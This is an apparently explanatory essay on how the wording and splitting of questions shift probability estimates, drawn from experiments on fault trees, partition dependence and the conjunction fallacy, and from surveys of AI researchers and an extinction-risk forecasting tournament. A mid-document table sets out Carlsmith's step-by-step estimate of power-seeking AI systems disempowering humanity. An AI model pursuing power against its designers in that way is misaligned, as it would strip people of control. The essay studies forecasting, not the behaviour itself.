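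Hill interviewed 32 men trained in search planning at a search and rescue conference and showed them a map of a fictional incident. A deer hunter had gone missing in an area bounded mostly by water, with five places where he could have walked out. Each planner first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside and outside the area. Half of them then judged the five exits one at a time, while the other half judged five segments inside the area.

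The planners who considered the exits first gave the rest of the world an average of 19 percent, but their estimates for the five exits totaled 72 percent. The other group first gave the search area 82 percent, and their estimates for its segments totaled 107 percent. Of the 32 planners, 25 gave the parts a higher total than the whole.

Hill then asked everyone to estimate the two overall chances again. After judging the exits one by one, planners raised their average estimate for the rest of the world only from 19 to 22 percent. In the other group, that average fell from 16 to 14 percent. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 planners raised their estimate for the category they had unpacked. Experience didn't seem to prevent the increase, since 8 of those 11 came from the more experienced half of the sample.

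A high total for the parts doesn't necessarily mean that someone has become much more worried about the whole. The planners who gave the exits 72 percent didn't then believe that the hunter had probably left. The woman whose five causes of extinction added up to 6 percent might still say about 2 percent if asked the original question again. Hill's study can't show which answer was better, because the hunter didn't exist. Hill suggests having half of a planning team unpack the search area and the other half unpack the ways out of it, but warns that too much attention to the exits could make searchers abandon the right area too soon.

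### When naming causes lowers the estimate

Subadditivity is robust when people judge the parts separately, but merely naming some parts within a single question has a less reliable effect. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) point out in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* that Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky's 1997 extension of support theory predicted this effect in three problems and found it in two. It appeared, for example, when "homicide" became "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger".

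Probability estimates seem to depend on which parts of a category the question names. Hadjichristidis and colleagues gave 162 students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, such as one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students estimated the chance that Sarah hates some types of pets. Others saw the same question with a typical example added ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an atypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the descriptions, the average estimates were 56.2 percent with no example, 57.3 percent with a typical example and 44.6 percent with an atypical one. All three versions cover the same pets, so adding an atypical example should not have lowered the estimate.

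Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, again found that naming typical examples made no difference and naming atypical ones lowered the estimate. Psychologists call it *superadditivity* when a category gets a higher estimate than its parts combined or its unpacked description. The paper's explanation is that people interpret a category through its typical members. Someone who reads "types of pets a child might hate" already has something like a tarantula in mind, so naming tarantulas adds nothing. Naming horses draws attention to a weak case, and people seem to average it with the strong ones instead of adding it. If the same applies to extinction, a question about "a supervolcano or any other cause" could get a lower answer than one about "any cause".

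Superadditivity can also occur with just two possibilities, where support theory requires a total of exactly 100 percent. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (1999), Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people how likely it is that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and other people how likely the reverse is. The two average probabilities added up to less than 100 percent. Most people know almost nothing that favours either answer. They may have given the claim they were asked about a low probability because they had little evidence for it, without considering that they had just as little for the alternative.

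Attaching a number to each cause can also make the total seem smaller. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) told 376 people that everyone had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. One group read that a single kind of flea carried the infection, another read a list of seven kinds, and a third saw the same list with a probability beside each kind, such as 8 percent, with the seven adding up to 58 percent. Participants then used an unnumbered slider, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100, to rate how likely people were to catch the infection.

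| What participants read, besides the 58% total | Average rating |
|---|---|
| One cause | 56.2 |
| Seven causes without probabilities | 61.1 |
| Seven causes with their probabilities | 47.9 |

The list alone raised the rating, as support theory predicts, but adding the small percentages lowered it below its original level. In another of Karmarkar and Kupor's experiments, one group read that a medicine gives 70 percent of people a headache through its effect on one protein. A second group read that it also gives another 0.001 percent a headache through a different protein. The total risk described to the second group was slightly higher, but its average rating was lower, at 6.9 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 7.5 for the first group.

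Since the participants already knew the total probability, their ratings measure how likely the event felt rather than what they calculated. The result is therefore more relevant to people who read risk estimates than to those who make them. A forecaster who estimates each cause in a long list will probably arrive at a high total, but readers who see the separate estimates, such as 1 percent for one cause and 0.5 percent for another, may worry less than if they had seen only the total.

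### Could it just be noise?

Support theory attributes subadditivity to the way people represent descriptions. A rival explanation is that people reason roughly as probability theory requires, but from a small and unreliable set of mental examples. According to *The Bayesian Sampler*, people judge probability by bringing cases to mind and counting how many fit. A few cases are weak evidence that an event is impossible, even if it occurs in none of them, so the model moves every estimate some way towards 50 percent. Random counting errors would have a similar effect, because when an event is rare, there are far more chances to count it by mistake than to miss it.

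One simple version of the adjustment adds one imaginary case in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. If the event occurs in k of N imagined cases, the estimate is

(k + 1) / (N + 2)

Suppose the woman with the extinction estimates imagines 98 futures and humanity dies out in one of them, because of AI. She will estimate (1 + 1)/100, or 2 percent, both for extinction from any cause and for extinction caused by AI. The other four causes occur in none of her futures, so she gives each (0 + 1)/100, or 1 percent. The five causes add up to 6 percent, so the model reproduces both of her answers without assuming that the list reminded her of anything.

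*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a later version of the model, gives the general result. If the adjustment adds an amount c to the estimate for an event that never occurs in the sample, the estimates for m separate parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, by (m − 1) × c on average. In the woman's case c is 1 percentage point, so the gap is 4 points. If the parts cover every possibility, their total exceeds 100 percent by (m − 2) × c on average. With two parts the excess is zero, which matches the medical students' 99 percent.

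If the woman's answers come from this process, both are too high, since humanity died out in only about 1 percent of the futures she imagined.

The sampling model can't account for all the evidence by itself, at least in this simple form. For the four heart attack outcomes to total 164 percent, 2 × c would have to be 64 percent. That would make c 32 percent, and no average estimate could be lower than c, but the physicians gave death in hospital only 14 percent. The model also implies that the total for a complete set of possibilities depends on how many there are, not on how much evidence supports them. But Koehler and colleagues found higher totals for students who had taken typical courses. The model could explain that only if people imagined fewer cases when they had more relevant evidence.

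The accounts are partly compatible. *The Bayesian Sampler* allows that some cases come to mind more easily than others, and listing causes could change which cases people think of. It seems likely that small, unavoidable errors push up every low estimate, and that naming a cause raises its estimate further by bringing more cases of it to mind.

### Splitting a cause into steps

The experiments above divide an event into alternatives, any one of which is enough, so the probabilities add. A forecaster can also divide a single route to an event into successive steps that must all happen. Then the probabilities multiply:

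P(all steps) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

Six steps that must all happen, each with a probability of 80 percent, have a combined probability of about 26 percent. At 60 percent each, the combined probability is about 5 percent. Adding steps therefore tends to lower an estimate, unlike listing more causes, which tends to raise it.

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, first published in 2021. He estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against their designers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

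| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that don't | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
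| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The overall estimate is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities of the steps. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise it from 5 to 12 percent. A reader who now regards the first two steps as settled would get 9.9 percent from the other four. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

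The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sees a mistake in such chains that he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people can make almost anything look improbable, including things that have already happened, by dividing it into enough steps. One reason is that when they estimate each step, they don't fully account for success at the earlier ones. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent overall. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than 50 percent. Yudkowsky also thinks that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent and forget other routes to the same result. His criticism of Silver's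 method doesn't depend on Trump's victory, which doesn't prove Silver wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

The objection that multiplying the probabilities of steps ignores other routes to the same outcome is much older. The report of Project Cyclops, an early 1970s study on how to detect intelligent life elsewhere, discusses listing every step that led to technological life on Earth and multiplying the probabilities. The more steps someone lists, the closer the product gets to zero. By the same reasoning, each of us was almost certain never to be born, because our ancestors had to meet in exactly the right pairs. But if they had met in different pairs, other people would exist and life would have gone on much the same. The product gives the probability of one exact route to technological life, when the question was how likely such life was to arise by any route.

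Multiplication still gives the correct probability for a route if each step's probability takes the earlier steps into account. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional in this way, and he gave one step 95 percent. The objection about other routes applies only if someone reads his 5 percent as the total risk from AI. That figure covers one kind of catastrophe and leaves out others, such as people using obedient systems to do terrible harm. A complete estimate would multiply the steps along each route and then add up the routes, correcting for overlap.

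People may well overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole, without the steps written out. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws succeed only 48 percent of the time. People seem to anchor on the high probability of a single step. In the conjunction fallacy, they even judge a combination of events more probable than one of the events alone.

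A useful check is to split one of the steps again. If a step with a probability of 80 percent becomes two, the new steps need to average about 89 percent for the total to stay the same. A forecaster who gives each of them 80 percent has cut the total by a fifth just by splitting the step. The sampling model suggests why this mistake is easy to make. Someone who imagines 18 cases in which a step never fails will give it a probability of 19/20, or 95 percent, and six such steps multiply to only 74 percent. If the same person imagines 18 futures in which none of five causes of extinction occurs, they will give each cause 1/20, and the five add up to 25 percent.

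## Does the number of categories on a list shift the estimates?

In most of the experiments on naming causes, people judged each category separately. The Stanford doctors instead had to divide 100 percent among the entries on a list, and the list still influenced their estimates. The number of entries may be part of the reason.

### A car that won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. In the best-known experiment on lists, *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. One group saw six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems". The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Participants then estimated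 how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the averages:

| Branch | Full list (93 people) | First short list (29 people) | Second short list (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
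| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

On the first short list, "all other problems" also had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief. These four entries together received 46.8 percent on the full list, but "all other problems" received only 14 percent on the short one. Most of the difference went to the branches still named, and the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. On the second short list, "all other problems" received 22.7 percent, but it should have received 61.1 percent to match the full list.

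"Should have" means only that the groups would then have agreed. The comparison doesn't show which list led to more accurate estimates of why cars fail to start. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues got the same result and also found that people who saw a short diagram thought starting failures less likely overall. If the same is true of extinction estimates, a survey that names only AI and nuclear war will get higher figures for those two, and a lower figure for "anything else", than a survey with a longer list.

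### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people begin by giving each of the n outcomes on a list the same probability, 1/n. This is the *ignorance prior*, the probability each outcome gets when nothing else is known. People then adjust their estimates towards what they actually believe, but not far enough. As a result, their estimates shift with the number of outcomes into which the possibilities are divided, an effect called *partition dependence*.

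A simple formula for this is

p = λ/n + (1 − λ)q

where p is the estimate the person gives, q is the estimate they would give if the list had no influence, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the equal share. If λ is 0, the list has no effect. If λ is 1, the person ignores everything they know and divides the probability equally.

Suppose λ is 0.3 and the person's real belief about an outcome is 5 percent. On a list of two categories, the estimate is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5 percent. On a list of five, it is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5 percent. On a list of twenty, the equal share is also 5 percent, so the estimate matches the real belief. On a list of fifty, the estimate falls to 4.1 percent. A longer list therefore lowers the estimate for any category that isn't itself split.

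Splitting an entry has the opposite effect on its total, because each piece gets its own equal share. If k of the n entries belong to one category, and the person's real belief in that category is Q, the entries add up to

kλ/n + (1 − λ)Q

In the report's first table, extinction is one of two outcomes on the short list and is split into five of the six outcomes on the long one. With λ at 0.3 and a real belief of 4 percent, the total estimate for extinction would be 17.8 percent on the short list and 27.8 percent on the long one. Each list would still add up to 100 percent, so nobody could spot the problem from one list alone.

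Many people give extinction far less than 17.8 percent, which limits how large λ can be for them. On a list of n outcomes, the formula never produces an estimate below λ/n. Someone who answers 2 percent to a yes-or-no question about extinction must therefore have a λ of 4 percent or less, provided that she has two outcomes in mind. Moving her to the six-outcome list could then add at most 1.3 percentage points, which would raise her estimate by about two-thirds.

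### One event, two wordings

Shortening a list also changes what people are thinking about, so the car experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of entries. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by keeping the event the same and changing only the wording. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, with an equal share of 1/2 each. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, with an equal share of 1/7 each. Both groups already knew that a week has seven days, so the second wording didn't bring up any possibilities that the first group was unaware of.

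Across three questions of this kind, 49 percent of people who saw the second wording gave the equal share it suggested, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the first. To check whether the second wording merely makes people more cautious, Fox and Rottenstreich asked how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Counting the seven days equally gives 5/7, which is higher than 1/2, and the average estimate rose from 61 percent with the first wording to 72 percent with the second.

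They also tested people who had some evidence to judge from. Participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant, K.T., and learned that the company would make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants. The median estimate of K.T.'s chances was 40 percent when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23 percent when it suggested that each applicant had an equal 1/10 chance. In another test, people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors rose by more than any other of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. The bet was chosen by 23 percent of people who saw the two-outcome wording, compared with 11 percent of those who saw the other wording.

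These studies were small, with 42 to 144 participants each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the five with 603 American adults recruited online. It was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the methods and planned analysis before the data came in. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the two-outcome wording. The last column gives a rough value of λ, calculated from the formula by dividing the difference between the average estimates by the difference between the equal shares.

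| Event | Equal shares suggested | Average estimates | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 1/2 and 1/7 | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 1/2 and 1/7 | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM rises most of 30 stocks | 1/2 and 1/30 | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 1/2 and 5/7 | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.47 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 1/2 and 1/10 | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.31 |

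The effect clearly held for the job offer, where it was about as large as in 2003, and for both weather questions, where it was roughly half the original size. The lacrosse result is borderline, since a difference appeared in a test comparing the ranking of the answers but not in one comparing the averages. None of the planned tests showed a reliable effect for the stock question.

The bet result did not replicate either. This time 21 percent took the bet with the two-outcome wording and 24 percent with the other, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original that could easily be chance. The original result was weak evidence because it had only just passed a lenient statistical test. The replication also paid everyone a fixed fee, whereas in 2003 some participants received whatever they had chosen. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa,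 2025), the published review of the replication, includes a reviewer's suggestion that choices may behave differently from stated probabilities. The odds may also have mattered, because the bet is worth more than 10 dollars on average only if IBM's chance is above 20 percent. The median estimates in the separate stock question were 10 and 5 percent, and a modest shift at that level wouldn't change many people's choice.

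The stock estimates hardly moved, probably because many people thought of a contest among 30 companies whichever wording they saw. About 41 percent of each group gave an answer within five percentage points of 1/30. The same may be true of the lacrosse question, in which Ding and Feldman told participants how many teams there were. Among people who got the stock question first, the averages were further apart, at 22 and 14 percent. Earlier questions may therefore have weakened the effect for the others, but Ding and Feldman conclude that any influence of the order was probably very small.

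Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies held up. One of the three is the study with the Sunday, lacrosse and stock questions, and they decided only after seeing the data that two successes out of three were enough for it to count. They disclose this, and the stronger results don't depend on it. The results suggest that partition dependence is real in stated probabilities, though often smaller than the 2003 figures suggested, and unproven for bets. The values of λ vary too much for a single number to describe how people treat lists in general. They are also probably underestimates, because they are calculated as if everyone adopted the partition that the wording suggested. In the Sunday question, a third of the people given the two-outcome wording still answered close to 1/7.

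### Equal shares or forgotten causes?

Like Fox and Clemen's account, support theory predicts that people will give "all other problems" too little probability on a short list. Support theory holds that a more detailed description makes the evidence for an event seem stronger, so it explains the error by what the descriptions bring to mind, whereas Fox and Clemen explain it by the number of entries.

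Suppose a survey has a line for "engineered pandemic". Adding examples of pathogens to that line gives more detail but leaves the number of entries, and so the equal share, unchanged. Replacing it with separate lines for engineered viruses and engineered bacteria adds an entry. Under support theory, either change could raise the total estimate for engineered pandemics, but the equal-shares account predicts an increase only from the second.

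In the car experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the branches had only small effects, while presenting one branch as two made it seem more important. This favours the equal-shares account, though support theory is compatible with a small effect of detail. Fox and Clemen also found partition dependence when people judged continuous quantities. Forgotten possibilities probably don't explain that result, since it is hard to see what someone could forget when dividing a range of temperatures into intervals.

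Fox and Clemen considered three older explanations of the car experiment. Named causes may come to mind more easily, people may be unsure what each category covers, or they may take the list as a hint about what the researcher considers important. Fox and Clemen concluded that none of these can fully explain partition dependence.

Equal shares can't fully account for the car experiment either. The first short list merged four of the full list's seven entries into one of four, so their combined equal share fell from 4/7 to 1/4. According to the formula, merging them should lower their total by λ × (4/7 − 1/4), which is at most 32.1 percentage points, when λ is 1. The actual drop was 32.8 points on the first short list and 38.4 on the second. With groups of fewer than 30 people, those figures could be off by several points. But a λ near 1 would also have made the entries on each list almost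 equal, and on the first short list they ranged from 11.6 to 43.2 percent. Something else must also have affected the estimates, most likely that people forgot or neglected the missing causes. That would also explain why the short diagram made starting failures seem less likely overall, since that question didn't ask anyone to divide up a total.

The physicians' estimates for the four heart attack outcomes defeat the formula too, for the same reason that they defeat the simple sampling model.

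The accounts can be combined. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) models an estimate as a weighted mix of the support for an event and an equal-shares term. In the formula above, q can therefore depend on what the descriptions bring to mind. Removing a cause from a list can then lower its estimated probability both because people forget it and because it no longer has its own line.

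### Do experts do better?

Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the car experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full list and sixteen saw the first short one. The mechanics with the short list assigned 21.5 percent to "all other problems", but needed to assign 44.1 percent to match the full list. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people. The results are slightly more favorable to the mechanics than that description, because they gave the category about half the share needed to match the full list, while students with the same short list gave it less than a third. The groups were too small to establish the size of the difference.

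Later work also found that knowledge of the subject reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject of a fault tree still adjusted too little for missing branches, but were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less. Two of Fox and Clemen's studies found that partition dependence shrank as knowledge of the subject grew. In another of their studies, leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias even though they work with probability judgments professionally, so general skill with probabilities doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

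*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* offers a reason why knowledge might help. For a yes-or-no question, the simple sampling model added one imaginary case on each side. For a list, it can add one for each of the n outcomes. If an outcome occurs in k of the N cases that come to mind, the estimate is

(k + 1) / (N + n)

This is the earlier formula with q = k/N and λ = n/(N + n). For a list of five categories (n = 5), λ is 0.5 for someone who can think of 5 relevant cases (N = 5) and 0.05 for someone who can think of 95. On this view, the pull towards equal shares is a reasonable response to limited evidence, whereas Fox and Clemen see it as a failure to adjust. Both accounts fit the finding that people rely more on equal shares when they know less or feel less confident.

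A very confident forecaster may resist the influence of a list and still be badly wrong. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 percent of the time. A forecaster may also know more about some categories on a list than others. An AI researcher who fills in a survey on extinction may have firm views about AI and only vague ones about pathogens, in which case the length of the list would affect her pandemic estimate more than her AI estimate.

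Letting people give a range instead of a single figure doesn't remove the effect. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two studies in which ranges shifted with the suggested partition, just as single figures do. But when the wording conflicted with the correct partition, some participants widened their range to cover the probabilities implied by both. Someone who can't decide whether the Sunday question has two possible answers or seven, for example, could reply "between 14 and 50 percent".

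## Do published estimates of human extinction fit the estimates for its causes?

Most of the experiments on grouping were about illnesses, cars and the weather, but several surveys have asked about both extinction as a whole and its causes, so we can compare the two. The best-known figures date from 2008 to 2023. Much has changed since then, especially in AI, so these figures are better evidence of how people answer such questions than of how much danger there is today.

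### The survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differ only in the cause and the time limit, and their exact wordings are in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader.

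| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

An extinction that happens because humans can't control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. The question about control should therefore get the lower answer, but its median answer was twice as high.

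Nobody answered both questions, so this doesn't show that any respondent was incoherent. Someone who gave 10 percent to a loss of control might have given 15 percent to AI advances in general. The rule that the median for a part can't exceed the median for the whole applies only when the same people answer both questions. Still, Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views, and a large gap between their estimates would mean that the wording had changed the answers.

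The gap is smaller than the difference in medians makes it look. People favor round numbers such as 5 and 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. Here the share who answered at least 10 percent rose from 47 to 51 percent, just enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large roughly one time in ten. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although only 149 and 162 people answered those questions.

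With the 100-year limit added, the share of respondents who answered at least 10 percent fell from 47 to 41 percent, as it should, although the median stayed at 5 percent. Chance would produce a drop that large only about one time in a hundred.

Some respondents may have read the question about control as "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction?" Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that humans will lose control of AI, and a 40 percent chance that extinction would follow if they did. Her answer to the question as written should be 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percent. If she takes the loss of control for granted, she will answer 40 percent. A few such readings would be enough to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

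AI Impacts uses the part-whole rule to combine the answers. If the typical respondent gives at least 5 percent to extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, they must give at least 5 percent to it happening at any time. That reasoning is sound here, but applying it to the question about control would raise the figure for AI advances in general to 10 percent. People who were asked directly about AI advances in general gave a median of 5 percent.

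Nearly all respondents also answered a question that assumed machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent, and 38 percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent. That share is lower than for any of the three extinction questions, even though "extremely bad" seems to cover more than extinction and the question assumed very capable AI. One possible reason is that these answers had to add up to 100 percent, whereas respondents judged extinction by itself in the other questions. Another is that some respondents may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. Because the same people answered both kinds of question, the anonymised data released by Grace and colleagues could show how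 many of them gave the narrower outcome the higher probability.

The survey has a much larger inconsistency in its forecasts of when AI will be able to do human work. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another group estimated the same for every *occupation*. Since occupations consist of tasks, the date for occupations shouldn't be much later. But the combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years that rounding can't explain. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note that the occupations group first considered four specific jobs and had to think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

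### The conjunction fallacy

Another possible explanation for the higher answers about control is the *conjunction fallacy*, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example from their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85 percent chose the second option. They argue that people judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how probable it is.

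Their experiments on forecasts are closer to the AI survey, because different people judged the two versions. One group of students estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. The average (geometric mean) was 2.2 percent for the flood from any cause and 3.1 percent for the flood caused by an earthquake. Professional forecasters at a 1982 conference also gave the more detailed event a higher probability. Their average estimate was 0.14 percent for a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year, and 0.47 percent for a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a break. The added detail makes the event less probable, but it also describes how the event could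 happen.

The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" could work the same way, since it suggests how AI might end humanity, while "future AI advances" leaves respondents to imagine how. This is similar to unpacking, where naming a cause brings it to mind.

The fallacy doesn't always appear. *Frequency Estimation and Semantic Ambiguity Do Not Eliminate Conjunction Bias, When It Occurs* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) reports a replication with 1,032 people that used the description of Linda and a similar one of a man named James. The effect appeared for Linda but not for James. So a more detailed question about extinction may not get a higher estimate. The result may depend on how convincing the detail is.

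In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson and colleagues (1993) found a comparable pattern in how people value insurance. On average, people said they would pay $14.12 for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight if it covered only terrorism, and $12.03 if it covered death for any reason. The any-reason policy pays out in every case that the terrorism policy does, so it can't be worth less. Different people priced the two policies, so again no individual was inconsistent. "Terrorism" probably brings a more specific and frightening scene to mind than "any reason" does.

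### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the probability of human extinction from several causes as well as the total. The participants were subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

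The tournament counted a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, the tournament's organiser, gives the superforecasters' medians for the period to 2100:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
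| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum of the causes** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
| **Any cause, from a separate question** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

The estimates for the separate causes add up to less than the estimate for the total, whereas in laboratory studies the parts usually add up to more than the whole. For extinction, the causes add up to only about half of the total. The gap is wider for earlier dates, but the institute asked about pathogens only for 2100. The remaining causes add up to 14 percent of the total for extinction by 2050 and 15 percent of the total for 2030.

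Part of the gap may reflect real dangers that the list leaves out. It doesn't include climate change or technologies nobody has invented yet, and it has no "other" category. The pathogen figures may also be less comparable than the others, because participants estimated those risks in a separate survey instead of debating them in the tournament. The institute's funders had worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous information.

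Much of the remaining mismatch comes from using medians. The medians for separate causes add up exactly to the median for the total if each forecaster's own estimates add up and the forecasters rank in the same order on every cause, so that whoever is most worried about AI is also most worried about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* mentions that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, but with only a tendency, the medians may not add up exactly. Means don't have this problem if the same people answer every question.

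Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, calculated both kinds of average for superforecasters and experts combined. He converted each person's forecast for 2100 into a yearly risk and left out anyone who answered exactly zero.

| Yearly extinction risk | AI | Nuclear | Natural, except pathogens | Sum of the three | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0129% | 0.00128% | 0.00006% | 0.0142% | 0.0287% |
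| Mean | 0.120% | 0.021% | 0.008% | 0.149% | 0.165% |

The median estimates for the three causes add up to half of the median estimate of total extinction risk, while the means add up to 90 percent of the mean estimate. Restoring the zero estimates barely changes the 90 percent figure. Most of the apparent gap therefore comes from using medians, and the remaining 10 percent is a plausible share for pathogens and the other omitted causes.

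Means have a weakness too, because they depend heavily on a few very worried people. The highest forecast in Grilo's data is a yearly risk of 4.04 percent, which amounts to a 96 percent chance of extinction by 2100. The close match between the means may therefore reflect the pessimists' consistency more than everyone else's. The choice of average also changes AI's share of the total risk, which is 45 percent if we divide the median for AI by the median for total risk, and 73 percent if we use means.

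Grilo analysed each question separately, so his figures can't show how many people gave a single cause a higher probability than extinction as a whole. This can be checked with the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, a public package of data and code that includes each participant's answers with the names removed.

The experts gave higher figures. Specialists in each field put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3 percent from AI and 1 percent from engineered pathogens, and *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports 0.55 percent from nuclear weapons. These add up to about 4.6 percent, compared with the median expert's 6 percent for extinction from any cause. This is a weaker test than the one for superforecasters because different experts supplied each figure. People who specialise in a danger may be more worried about it than other experts, which would make the sum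 too high.

A change of category may also help explain one of the tournament's better-known results. After it ended, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can fully replace human labor, would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that superforecasters then raised their median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent. But the original question was about extinction caused by AI, whereas the later one asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause. Superforecasters had already given 1 percent to extinction from any cause without assuming anything about AGI. Similarly, AI experts' estimates rose from 2 to 6 percent, and 6 percent was the median expert's estimate for extinction from any cause. Most participants probably understood that the later question was about AI, but some of the increase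 could come from the broader wording.

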